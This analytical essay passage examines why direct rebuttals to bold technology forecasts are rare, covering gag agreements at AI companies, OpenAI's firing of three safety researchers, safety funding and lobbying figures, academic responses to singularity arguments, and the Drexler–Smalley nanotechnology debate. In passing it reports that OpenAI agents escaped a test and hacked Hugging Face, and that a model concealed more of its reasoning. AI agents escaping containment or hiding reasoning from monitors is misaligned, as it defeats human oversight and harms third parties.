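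Contracts can restrict criticism more directly. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Piper's report Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from the promise. For some years before that, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed the agreement.

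Employees can also lose their jobs in disputes over criticism, and the real reason for the dispute is often unclear. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left Google after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the paper became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of the publicity about her departure.

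OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 is even harder to judge. That July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident, and Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, first written for the Wall Street Journal, says security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company.

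OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders add that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They have not said what the breach was.

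All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

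The evidence that could settle why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers is private. All three had voiced alarm in public before and kept their jobs, which counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI punishes criticism as such. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Balesni putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, and Korbak saying he was happy to be allowed to say that much of what OpenAI did made him unhappy. But the timing somewhat supports the researchers, because all three had been pressing the company to work more openly with others on safety. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If he is right, the dismissals may discourage criticism even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

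Outside critics are free to speak, but they depend on the companies for facts. Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, except to a few categories of information such as the designs of its models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Companies have good reasons to keep designs from their rivals, but an outsider testing a company's claim that its next model will be safe may need to see the information the company keeps secret.

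### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts within about a day.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the whistleblower left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He is therefore unlikely to have been trying to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so the crisis he warned of could have cost him more money. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to later. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, because people also give up money for mistaken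 beliefs.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI follow human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An employer that wanted to silence all criticism would hardly have allowed this.

### Critics have patrons too

Money can't fully explain why rebuttals are scarce, because many critics are not short of it. Manifund, a website that channels donations to research projects, lists the main funders of AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The listed figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals include some money twice because the funders also give to one another.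 Some of the 2026 figures are also rough. One is a doubled half-year total, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

Critics who worry more about power and fairness than about extinction have their own funders. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme to give the public more say over AI.

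The companies have far more money than their critics. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, roughly 700 times what the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety that year. This ratio overstates the companies' advantage in argument, because data centres don't persuade anyone and some of the spending had little to do with AI. But most of the safety money pays for technical research and very little for replies to forecasts, so critics also have less to spend on argument than the total suggests.

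Political spending is a better comparison, since its purpose is to persuade. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company. In the same three months, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the total for these three at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a tax definition of lobbying while the other two used the definition in the lobbying law. By POGO's count, the three companies spent 61 percent more than a year earlier.

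Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The midterm elections of November 2026 don't bear this out. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. (The tracking site Citation Needed lists only $37.3 million for Leading the Future, probably because it counts just the direct spending for or against candidates.)

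Two of the optimistic forecasters funded opposite sides in this contest. Andreessen gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in a single donation, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei's company also gave millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the race lost by Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law.

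Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's rate was higher partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also lost a planned donation over its part in defeating Bores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it $25 million and planned to give the same again, but withdrew after OpenAI's employees objected. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

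Given these sums, it is hard to argue that advocates of regulation lack the means to be heard, but the money does not fund rebuttals. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from people in technology. They disagree about which laws should govern AI, and neither spends anything to show that it won't work or that the world it leads to isn't worth having.

The funders of AI safety also have a stake in AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic they fund may find it easier to argue for more safety research than against building AI at all, though MIRI has found donors for the second view.

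### Warnings from the companies

After Coxon's resignation, both Amodei and Altman endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can keep up. Companies rarely call their own product a possible danger to humanity, so these endorsements seem to count against the idea that money favours optimism.

Sceptics say these warnings are a form of advertising, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. An essay in Prospect argues that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both proclaim the technology's power, and that journalists accept what insiders tell them while ignoring outside critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise to count. Researchers found a similar imbalance in American newspapers, where companies appeared in far more articles than activists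 did.

The advertising theory explains some warnings better than others. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, so a general warning about the industry may help it win customers and staff. But it gains nothing obvious when a senior employee says it has no plan. Coxon insisted his fears were not a "marketing stunt", and the fact that he gave up shares supports his claim. Sincere people can also work for a company that profits from their sincerity, so both explanations can be partly true.

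The companies' warnings challenge only the fourth of the five claims in an optimistic forecast, that the harms are manageable. They support the claims that the technology is possible and that it will come soon. No AI company has a reason to publish a thorough argument that its models will soon stop improving, or that cheap intelligence won't make food and housing cheap. Such doubts have to come from people outside the industry, who know less about what is happening inside it.

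### Motives and truth

Someone's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Strauss had good reason to praise atomic power, but his forecast would also have failed if it had come from someone with nothing to gain. So "they only say that because they own shares" is not a serious rebuttal, and neither is the reply that people who warn about AI are after grants.

Motives matter when a reader has to rely on someone's word. A chief executive would probably praise the company's technology whether or not it was any good, so the praise is weak evidence of quality. If the chief executive also publishes results from tests that anyone can repeat, readers can ignore the motive and check the results.

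Incentives matter most for how to interpret silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a forecast has a serious flaw which insiders would notice, and that nobody would report a flaw that doesn't exist. If insiders can speak freely, there might be a 90 percent chance that one of them would publish it. When nobody does, the probability of a flaw falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9 percent

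Now suppose that contracts, shares and fear of dismissal cut the chance of publication to 10 percent. The same silence leaves the probability at

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 percent

The lack of a rebuttal is a good reason to trust the forecast in the first case, but it is almost no evidence either way in the second.

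## Why universities have produced few direct replies

For decades, hardly any academic philosophers, historians or economists examined the boldest claims about AI, although they are trained to look for weak premises. University researchers also have less reason than employees of AI companies to keep quiet about a bad forecast. Few have signed agreements not to criticise anyone, and a professor with a secure job doesn't need a rebuttal to earn money.

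David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, noticed that few academics had discussed the singularity when he took up the subject. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which is what Chalmers means by the singularity. Good was an eminent scholar, but other scholars mostly ignored his article. The discussion went on in internet forums, popular books and workshops held by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Chalmers lists only a handful of academic exceptions, among them Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson.

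He guesses that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" put academics off. The way universities divide up knowledge probably mattered as much.

### A claim that no discipline owns

Kurzweil's forecast depends on claims about chips, brains, medicine, prices and the value of a very long life. A specialist can test one of these but has no special authority on the rest, and may have no professional reason to test even that one. Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress, for example, are claims about the history of technology, but a historian gets little credit for refuting something that no other historian believes. In a footnote to *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann remarked that academic historians of technology seemed to ignore the graphs as a crude reduction of a complicated history. He thought a public rebuttal "would be helpful".

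Policymakers then turn to the people who build the technology. In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement warning of extinction, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General cited it as the view of "scientists and experts". The political scientists Fisher and Severini object that knowing how today's systems work isn't enough to predict how technology will change society over decades. Such predictions depend partly on assumptions about history, so they want a wider range of people to count as experts.

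Nordmann also thought that collaboration between disciplines weakens criticism. In an article for an engineering magazine, which the Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes at length, he argued that experts are quick to doubt extraordinary claims in their own field. But in a large joint project, he said, they have to trust their colleagues' work and badly want the combination to succeed.

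### Nothing to study, and a reputation to lose

Many researchers need an object to study. The ecologist could test the kitchen machine's bacteria because the company already had a strain, but ten years earlier she would have had nothing to put in the soil. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points to a similar difference between bioethics and the ethics of nanotechnology. When bioethics began in the 1960s, doctors had been treating patients for thousands of years, whereas those who wanted to found "nanoethics" had to write about machines that nobody had built.

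Taking a strange idea seriously can also damage a scholar's reputation. After Chalmers presented his argument in New York in 2009, Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher in the audience, wrote on his blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that this was the sort of thing that "gives philosophy a bad name". He also wrote that Chalmers had a terrible haircut and read too much science fiction.

Pigliucci also made substantive objections. He complained that Chalmers had not defined his terms and had qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", which reduced the argument to a claim that something will happen unless something stops it. In the published paper, Chalmers defines the terms and limits defeaters to things that keep intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine. A famous professor could ignore the mockery and use the objections, but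 a graduate student looking for a first job might have picked another topic. We can't tell from one blog post how often that happened.

### The replies that an editor asked for

Chalmers thought the cure for a speculative subject was to set out the argument so plainly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. His version has three:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
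2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, within decades after that.
3. If so, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, again within decades.

All three hold only if there are no defeaters. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

The replies to Chalmers came because they were invited. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* at a party after a conference in Tucson, and then invited commentaries from several fields. The journal received enough to fill two issues. In his response, Chalmers counted 26 papers, whose authors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers and one economist. He judged about fifteen favourable or sympathetic to the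 idea of a singularity, three mildly sceptical and seven wholly sceptical.

Only about twelve of the 26 papers responding to Chalmers dealt mainly with whether the singularity or AI would happen at all. Six were mainly about consciousness or personal identity, which philosophers were already debating. Chalmers judged that only three of the seven full sceptics engaged with his premises in detail. He was assessing his own critics, so the count isn't neutral, but it fits the pattern elsewhere. Even when scholars were invited to respond and had a numbered argument to attack, most sceptics attacked something else.

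The AI researcher Drew McDermott was one of the three who did engage. He argued that a series of improvements can continue forever without passing some limit. If the first machine gains 10 points of intelligence over its designers, the next gains 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The arithmetic is correct, but Chalmers had defined each step as a gain of at least some fixed amount. With steps of at least 1 point, a thousand steps give at least 1,000 points. McDermott would therefore have to argue instead that at some level the machines can no longer manage a full step. Such an exchange is useful even if neither side wins, because it narrows the dispute to a question that evidence could settle.

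McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also said other subjects deserved more attention. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if the chance of a singularity within a century was even 1 percent, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

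### Nordmann's case for refusing

Nordmann had already given the fullest argument for directing attention elsewhere. He criticised both supporters and opponents in the debate about human enhancement, meaning technologies that might remove the limits of the human body and mind.

1. Someone states a harmless conditional. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
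2. The "if" drops out. Anyone who now doubts that research can stop ageing becomes an accomplice to murder, however remote the prospect of success. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".
3. Something other than evidence makes the prospect look close. It may be an exponential curve, or a demand that doubters prove the technology won't come.
4. Ethicists start debating the consequences. They have limited time, so problems that already exist get less of it.

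When Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder, he likewise assumes that AI would have saved the lives in question.

Nordmann quotes an example of a misleading curve from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words through electrodes. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, some four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. But "a similar rate" is ambiguous. Speech runs at about 750 letters a minute, which the devices would have reached by about 2013 if their speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years. If it had instead kept rising by the same number of bits each year, they would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

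On the burden of proof, Nordmann quotes Bostrom's remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption". Nordmann objects that the remark treats a lack of certainty as enough reason to take the possibility seriously. He points out that people who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the trend was real.

He also thought that critics make things worse by joining in, because an ethicist who condemns designer minds has accepted that they are coming. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, add that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it. By then there was a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on its ethical and social side, but too much of this work took the promises for granted. Few people had any incentive to provide what Nordmann and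 Rip called "reality checks".

Nordmann wanted academics to examine forecasts, starting with how credible a promise is and what problem it solves. He did this himself in a magazine article, arguing that progress had slowed since his grandmother's lifetime, which brought electric light, aeroplanes and antibiotics.

### Roache's defence of speculation

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that ethicists can't avoid speculation. King, Whitaker and Jones set out her reasoning in *Speculative Ethics*, though they mostly side with Nordmann. Some possible futures contain great harms or great benefits, and people need ethical judgement to work out which to avoid and which to pursue. If ethicists wait until a technology is imminent, other people will already have chosen its direction.

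Roache argued that ethicists should not skip unlikely futures, because the stakes matter as well as the odds. When a child is lost in a cave, a rescue team goes in even if it will probably fail. King and colleagues reply that if several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers, the rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. That is right if each cave holds one child, but if one cave holds fifty, it may be worth starting there despite the worse odds.

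Suppose a philosopher has one year for a project. She could write guidelines for existing brain implants, which would certainly spare 100 patients from harm, or rules for a technology that may never arrive, which would spare 5,000 people if it did.

- At a 1 percent chance of arrival: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 people
- At a 10 percent chance of arrival: 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 people

The break-even probability is 2 percent, so she should choose the implants in the first case and the future technology in the second. Nordmann and Roache could both accept this calculation. They would then disagree about the probability, which philosophers have no special training to estimate. King and colleagues reach a similar compromise, in which speculative futures have a place in ethics but scholars must weigh them against present problems by likelihood and by the harm or benefit involved.

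They also describe a case in which early ethics work paid off despite a bad forecast. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American effort to decode the human genome, imagined a clinic of 2010 in which doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. Medicine in 2010 was nowhere near this. But the genome project had spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, which helped produce guidelines and laws before the technology became common. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information.

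### What remains once the technology arrives

AI is now the main test of Nordmann's argument. His point about the missing "if" still holds, because it concerns logic. It also applies to warnings, since "if superintelligence comes, it may kill everyone" doesn't mean that superintelligence is coming. His demand that scholars check a promise before debating its ethics also holds up well.

The argument from scarce attention is weaker, because it depended on the predicted future being implausible. Nordmann's example of empty speculation was Bostrom's suggestion that people consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. In hindsight, Bostrom gave the better advice. The worry about lending credibility has also faded, since AI companies no longer need philosophers to make their products seem real. Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann overlooked the variety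 of ways to think about the future, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a brain implant let a woman with paralysis produce 62 words a minute, about two fifths of the speed of conversation, with roughly one word in four wrong. The 2020 forecast for brain devices was too early, as Nordmann expected, but engineers came much closer than his article suggested they would. He was right that reading thoughts is a different problem, because the implant picks up brain signals from attempts to move the mouth.

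### Aaronson's reason for leaving it alone

A scholar can decline to work on a forecast without objecting to others doing so. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did this in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post he wrote after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He agreed with Kurzweil that ending disease and death would be good, and that nothing known in physics ruled the singularity out. But people in his field can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it, and he had learned to look for an easier question that must be answered first. He also appealed to comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work where they are relatively most useful. Given how little anyone knew, he thought there was "relatively little worth saying" and that other people were already saying it well.

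This is a reasonable way to abstain. Aaronson had read the book, gave reasons that others could dispute, and was glad that a few people worked on the question. But his argument depends on those few people working on it properly. Someone who thinks the singularity is centuries away is unlikely to devote a career to it, so if everyone followed Aaronson's reasoning, most of the specialists would be believers and few would look for flaws.

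Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", which now looks badly wrong. Yudkowsky told him in the comments that he was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where one of his projects was marking AI-written text so that software could detect it. By then the subject had questions precise enough for someone with his skills to work on.

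### What has changed by 2026

Academics have largely stopped neglecting the subject. The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise, and economists have modelled how much AI could add to growth. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American academic economists, held a workshop on transformative AI.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, uses much the same method as Chalmers. They reduce the case for human extinction to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Then they list the ways either premise could fail. Scientists might hit a barrier, or governments might ban the research. Powerful AI might have harmless goals, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems.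 They roughly estimate the danger by judging how plausible each of these is. The paper responds to a frightening forecast, but it is just as useful against an optimistic one, because an optimist who expects very powerful AI has to rely on one of the last two possibilities.

Interdisciplinary work is still hard to sustain. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, founded in 2005, put philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists in one group. The *FHI Final Report* says the institute tried to protect them from "ordinary academic pressures". Oxford closed it in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money.

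Much of the new academic work on AI stays within single disciplines. Philosophers mostly ask whether powerful AI would be dangerous, and economists how much it would add to output. A reply to Amodei's forecast for medicine would need a biologist to judge which experiments AI can speed up, an economist to estimate who could afford the treatments, and an expert on biological weapons to assess how the same knowledge could be misused. Few academic posts reward specialists for writing such a reply together.

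Universities are also slow. Chalmers gave his talk in 2009, published the paper in 2010 and answered his critics in 2012. "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025, and at the same pace a symposium on it would finish in 2028.

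## The molecular nanotechnology debate, 1986 to 2006

Working scientists, including a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied directly to Eric Drexler's forecast of molecular nanotechnology. For twenty years, Drexler and his critics argued about whether machines could build products by placing molecules one at a time. They disposed of some bad objections but did not settle the main question.

### What Drexler proposed

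In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described an assembler, a machine a few hundred atoms across with a computer and a robotic arm. The arm would hold a reactive molecule against a half-finished object so that the two bonded only at the intended spot. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, sums up the promise as products of absolute precision made without pollution, near-immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system.

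One assembler would be useless, because atoms are so small. Richard Jones, a British physicist who doubts that Drexler's machines are practical, gives the figures for a replacement pancreas in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008). A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms, and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need

(10¹⁴ × 8 × 10¹⁰) / 10⁹ = 8 × 10¹⁵ seconds

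or about 250 million years. Drexler's solution was to let the first assembler build a copy of itself, let those two build two more, and so on. After 37 rounds there would be 137 billion assemblers, which together could finish the pancreas in about 16 hours.

The danger comes from the same doubling. Suppose each assembler consists of a billion carbon atoms and copies itself every hour. If nothing stopped them, the assemblers would contain more carbon than all life on Earth after 105 hours. This is the "grey goo" scenario. Drexler was never simply an optimist, and he devoted a chapter, "Engines of Destruction", to such dangers. He thought competition made nanotechnology almost inevitable, and said he advocated understanding nanotechnology, not nanotechnology itself.

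*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, supplied the engineering. One obvious problem is heat, which keeps every small object shaking. The tip of an arm typically strays from its target by

*d* = √(*kT* / *s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would stray by about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre), roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. Drexler therefore wanted rigid parts made from materials like diamond.

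Other critics had argued that, because of quantum uncertainty, nobody could be sure where the atoms were. *Virtual Molecular Reality*, an essay by Drexler's teacher Marvin Minsky, credits *Nanosystems* with calculating many such uncertainties and showing that these critics were usually wrong.

The book also describes a safer way to manufacture things. A desktop "nanofactory" would use conveyors and fixed arms to join small parts into larger ones, with no free-roaming replicators. The factory could still build another factory, but it couldn't move through the environment and consume it.

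### Early objections

In 1990 Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, wrote that public debate contained no critiques of whether nanotechnology could be done. He was introducing *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), in which the science journalist Simson Garfinkel tried to supply one. Garfinkel had shown Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected. Many laughed and called the predictions impossible. Others wouldn't comment because they wanted nothing to do with what they saw as science fiction.

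A few critics gave reasons. Robert Silbey, a chemist at MIT, said that molecules vibrate and bend, so they won't behave like rigid machine parts. His colleague Rick Danheiser thought that some rings of atoms in Drexler's computer designs couldn't exist. Drexler answered that he had calculated the vibrations. He said the rings are unstable mainly because they react with other molecules, which they would rarely meet inside a machine. He telephoned Danheiser, who agreed, according to Drexler.

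Garfinkel's harder question was how a limited set of tools could build a wide variety of products, when living cells use a different specialised protein for nearly every molecular fragment they handle. Drexler answered that a long series of simple operations can make something complicated, as in any factory. Garfinkel thought this only restated the question.

### Joy's warning and the reply to it

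Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves. He agreed with the optimists that these technologies would work, come soon and spread, but he denied that anyone could manage the harm. Only states could afford nuclear weapons, whereas a malicious individual might need only cheap equipment to start something that copies itself. Joy therefore thought the low price that optimists celebrate made the danger worse. He wanted scientists to refuse to work on these technologies.

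Brown and Duguid replied that Joy saw "no brakes" because he looked only at the technology. They thought he had skipped a step in his reasoning about nanotechnology, much as Nordmann later complained that ethicists did. Computer simulations suggested that Drexler's devices were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for getting from a simulation to a working system.

Brown and Duguid's best argument, which concerns the doubling, is that nothing copies itself in isolation. Copying needs material, energy and tolerable surroundings, and people can change the surroundings, as they did when they built sewers. Their example is the economist Thomas Malthus, who reasoned in the 1790s that population doubles every 25 years while food supply grows by a fixed amount, so that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people and only nine times as much food. Population in fact grew about sixfold,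 and food production kept up. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked with Drexler, had said that it was hard enough to design a machine that copies itself in a controlled laboratory, let alone one that could cope outdoors.

The 105-hour calculation assumes that every new assembler finds what it needs, and this objection challenges that assumption. It is a good answer to concerns about an accident with an early, fragile machine, but it is weaker against Joy's malicious individual, who would try to make the machine hardy. Brown and Duguid also relied on laboratories watching one another, which assumes that the work happens in laboratories that communicate with one another. They admitted that serious harm was possible and hoped that warnings like Joy's would prompt governments to build new institutions in time.

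Their doubts about robots now seem as mistaken as their remarks on language software. They cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had taken up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*. He was campaigning for a national research programme and worried that stories of grey goo would turn the public against it. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he wrote that nanoscale robots would "never" arrive.

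Smalley's argument, in extracts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, begins with the chemical bond. A bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so an assembler that adds one atom must also control all its neighbours, and needs an arm for each. The reaction takes place in a space about one nanometre across, which is too small for all the arms' fingers because they are made of atoms themselves. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that the atom being moved would bond to the finger and not come off.

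Smalley's objection applied only at the smallest scale. Bishop (1997) quoted him as saying that above one nanometre Drexler's picture of a robot assembler "almost certainly will work".

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to one another. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The letter was a fair answer to the article, although Drexler had admitted in 1990 that his language had sometimes suggested atom-by-atom construction.

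*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three more letters. Smalley apologised if he had misrepresented Drexler, and treated Drexler's mention of enzymes as a description of the assembler's design. He asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon.

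But Drexler had mentioned enzymes only to show that chemistry doesn't need fingers, and his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the molecules together in a vacuum, and holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He said that most of the questions about control and errors were engineering questions.

Smalley complained that Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry. He wrote that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will usually react in the wrong way, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Drexler had said that when a reaction goes wrong, a designer could choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley suspected that the list of reliable reactions was "very, very short".

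Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that many work in organic solvents, and in 2004 Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Smalley's objection that mechanical assembly would work for only a short list of reactions was much better. Garfinkel had raised the same question in 1990, but Smalley raised it only in the last letter, so the exchange ended just as the two men reached their real disagreement. Neither could point to an experiment that settled it. Earlier in 2003, researchers in Osaka had used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, by mechanical force alone. That showed "sticky fingers" could let go in at least one case, at a very low temperature, but a single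 reaction did not answer the objection that the list would be short.

Both men also argued from consequences, which have no bearing on whether the chemistry works. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler wrote that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect disarm itself.

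Smalley's reputation probably persuaded more people than his chemistry did. In a second open letter, Drexler conceded that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective" in changing how people saw the issue. Specialists were less impressed. On his blog, Soft Machines, Jones wrote in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* that the exchange was not the killer blow sceptics had hoped for. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who moves single atoms in his work, said that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal. But Moriarty made a more careful version of Smalley's short-list objection: he couldn't see why the proposal's supporters thought a scheme worked out for a few materials would extend to practically every element.

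### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones raises a different objection in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He accepts Drexler's most persuasive argument, that tiny machines are possible because living cells are full of them, but denies that it supports designs based on rigid gears and bearings.

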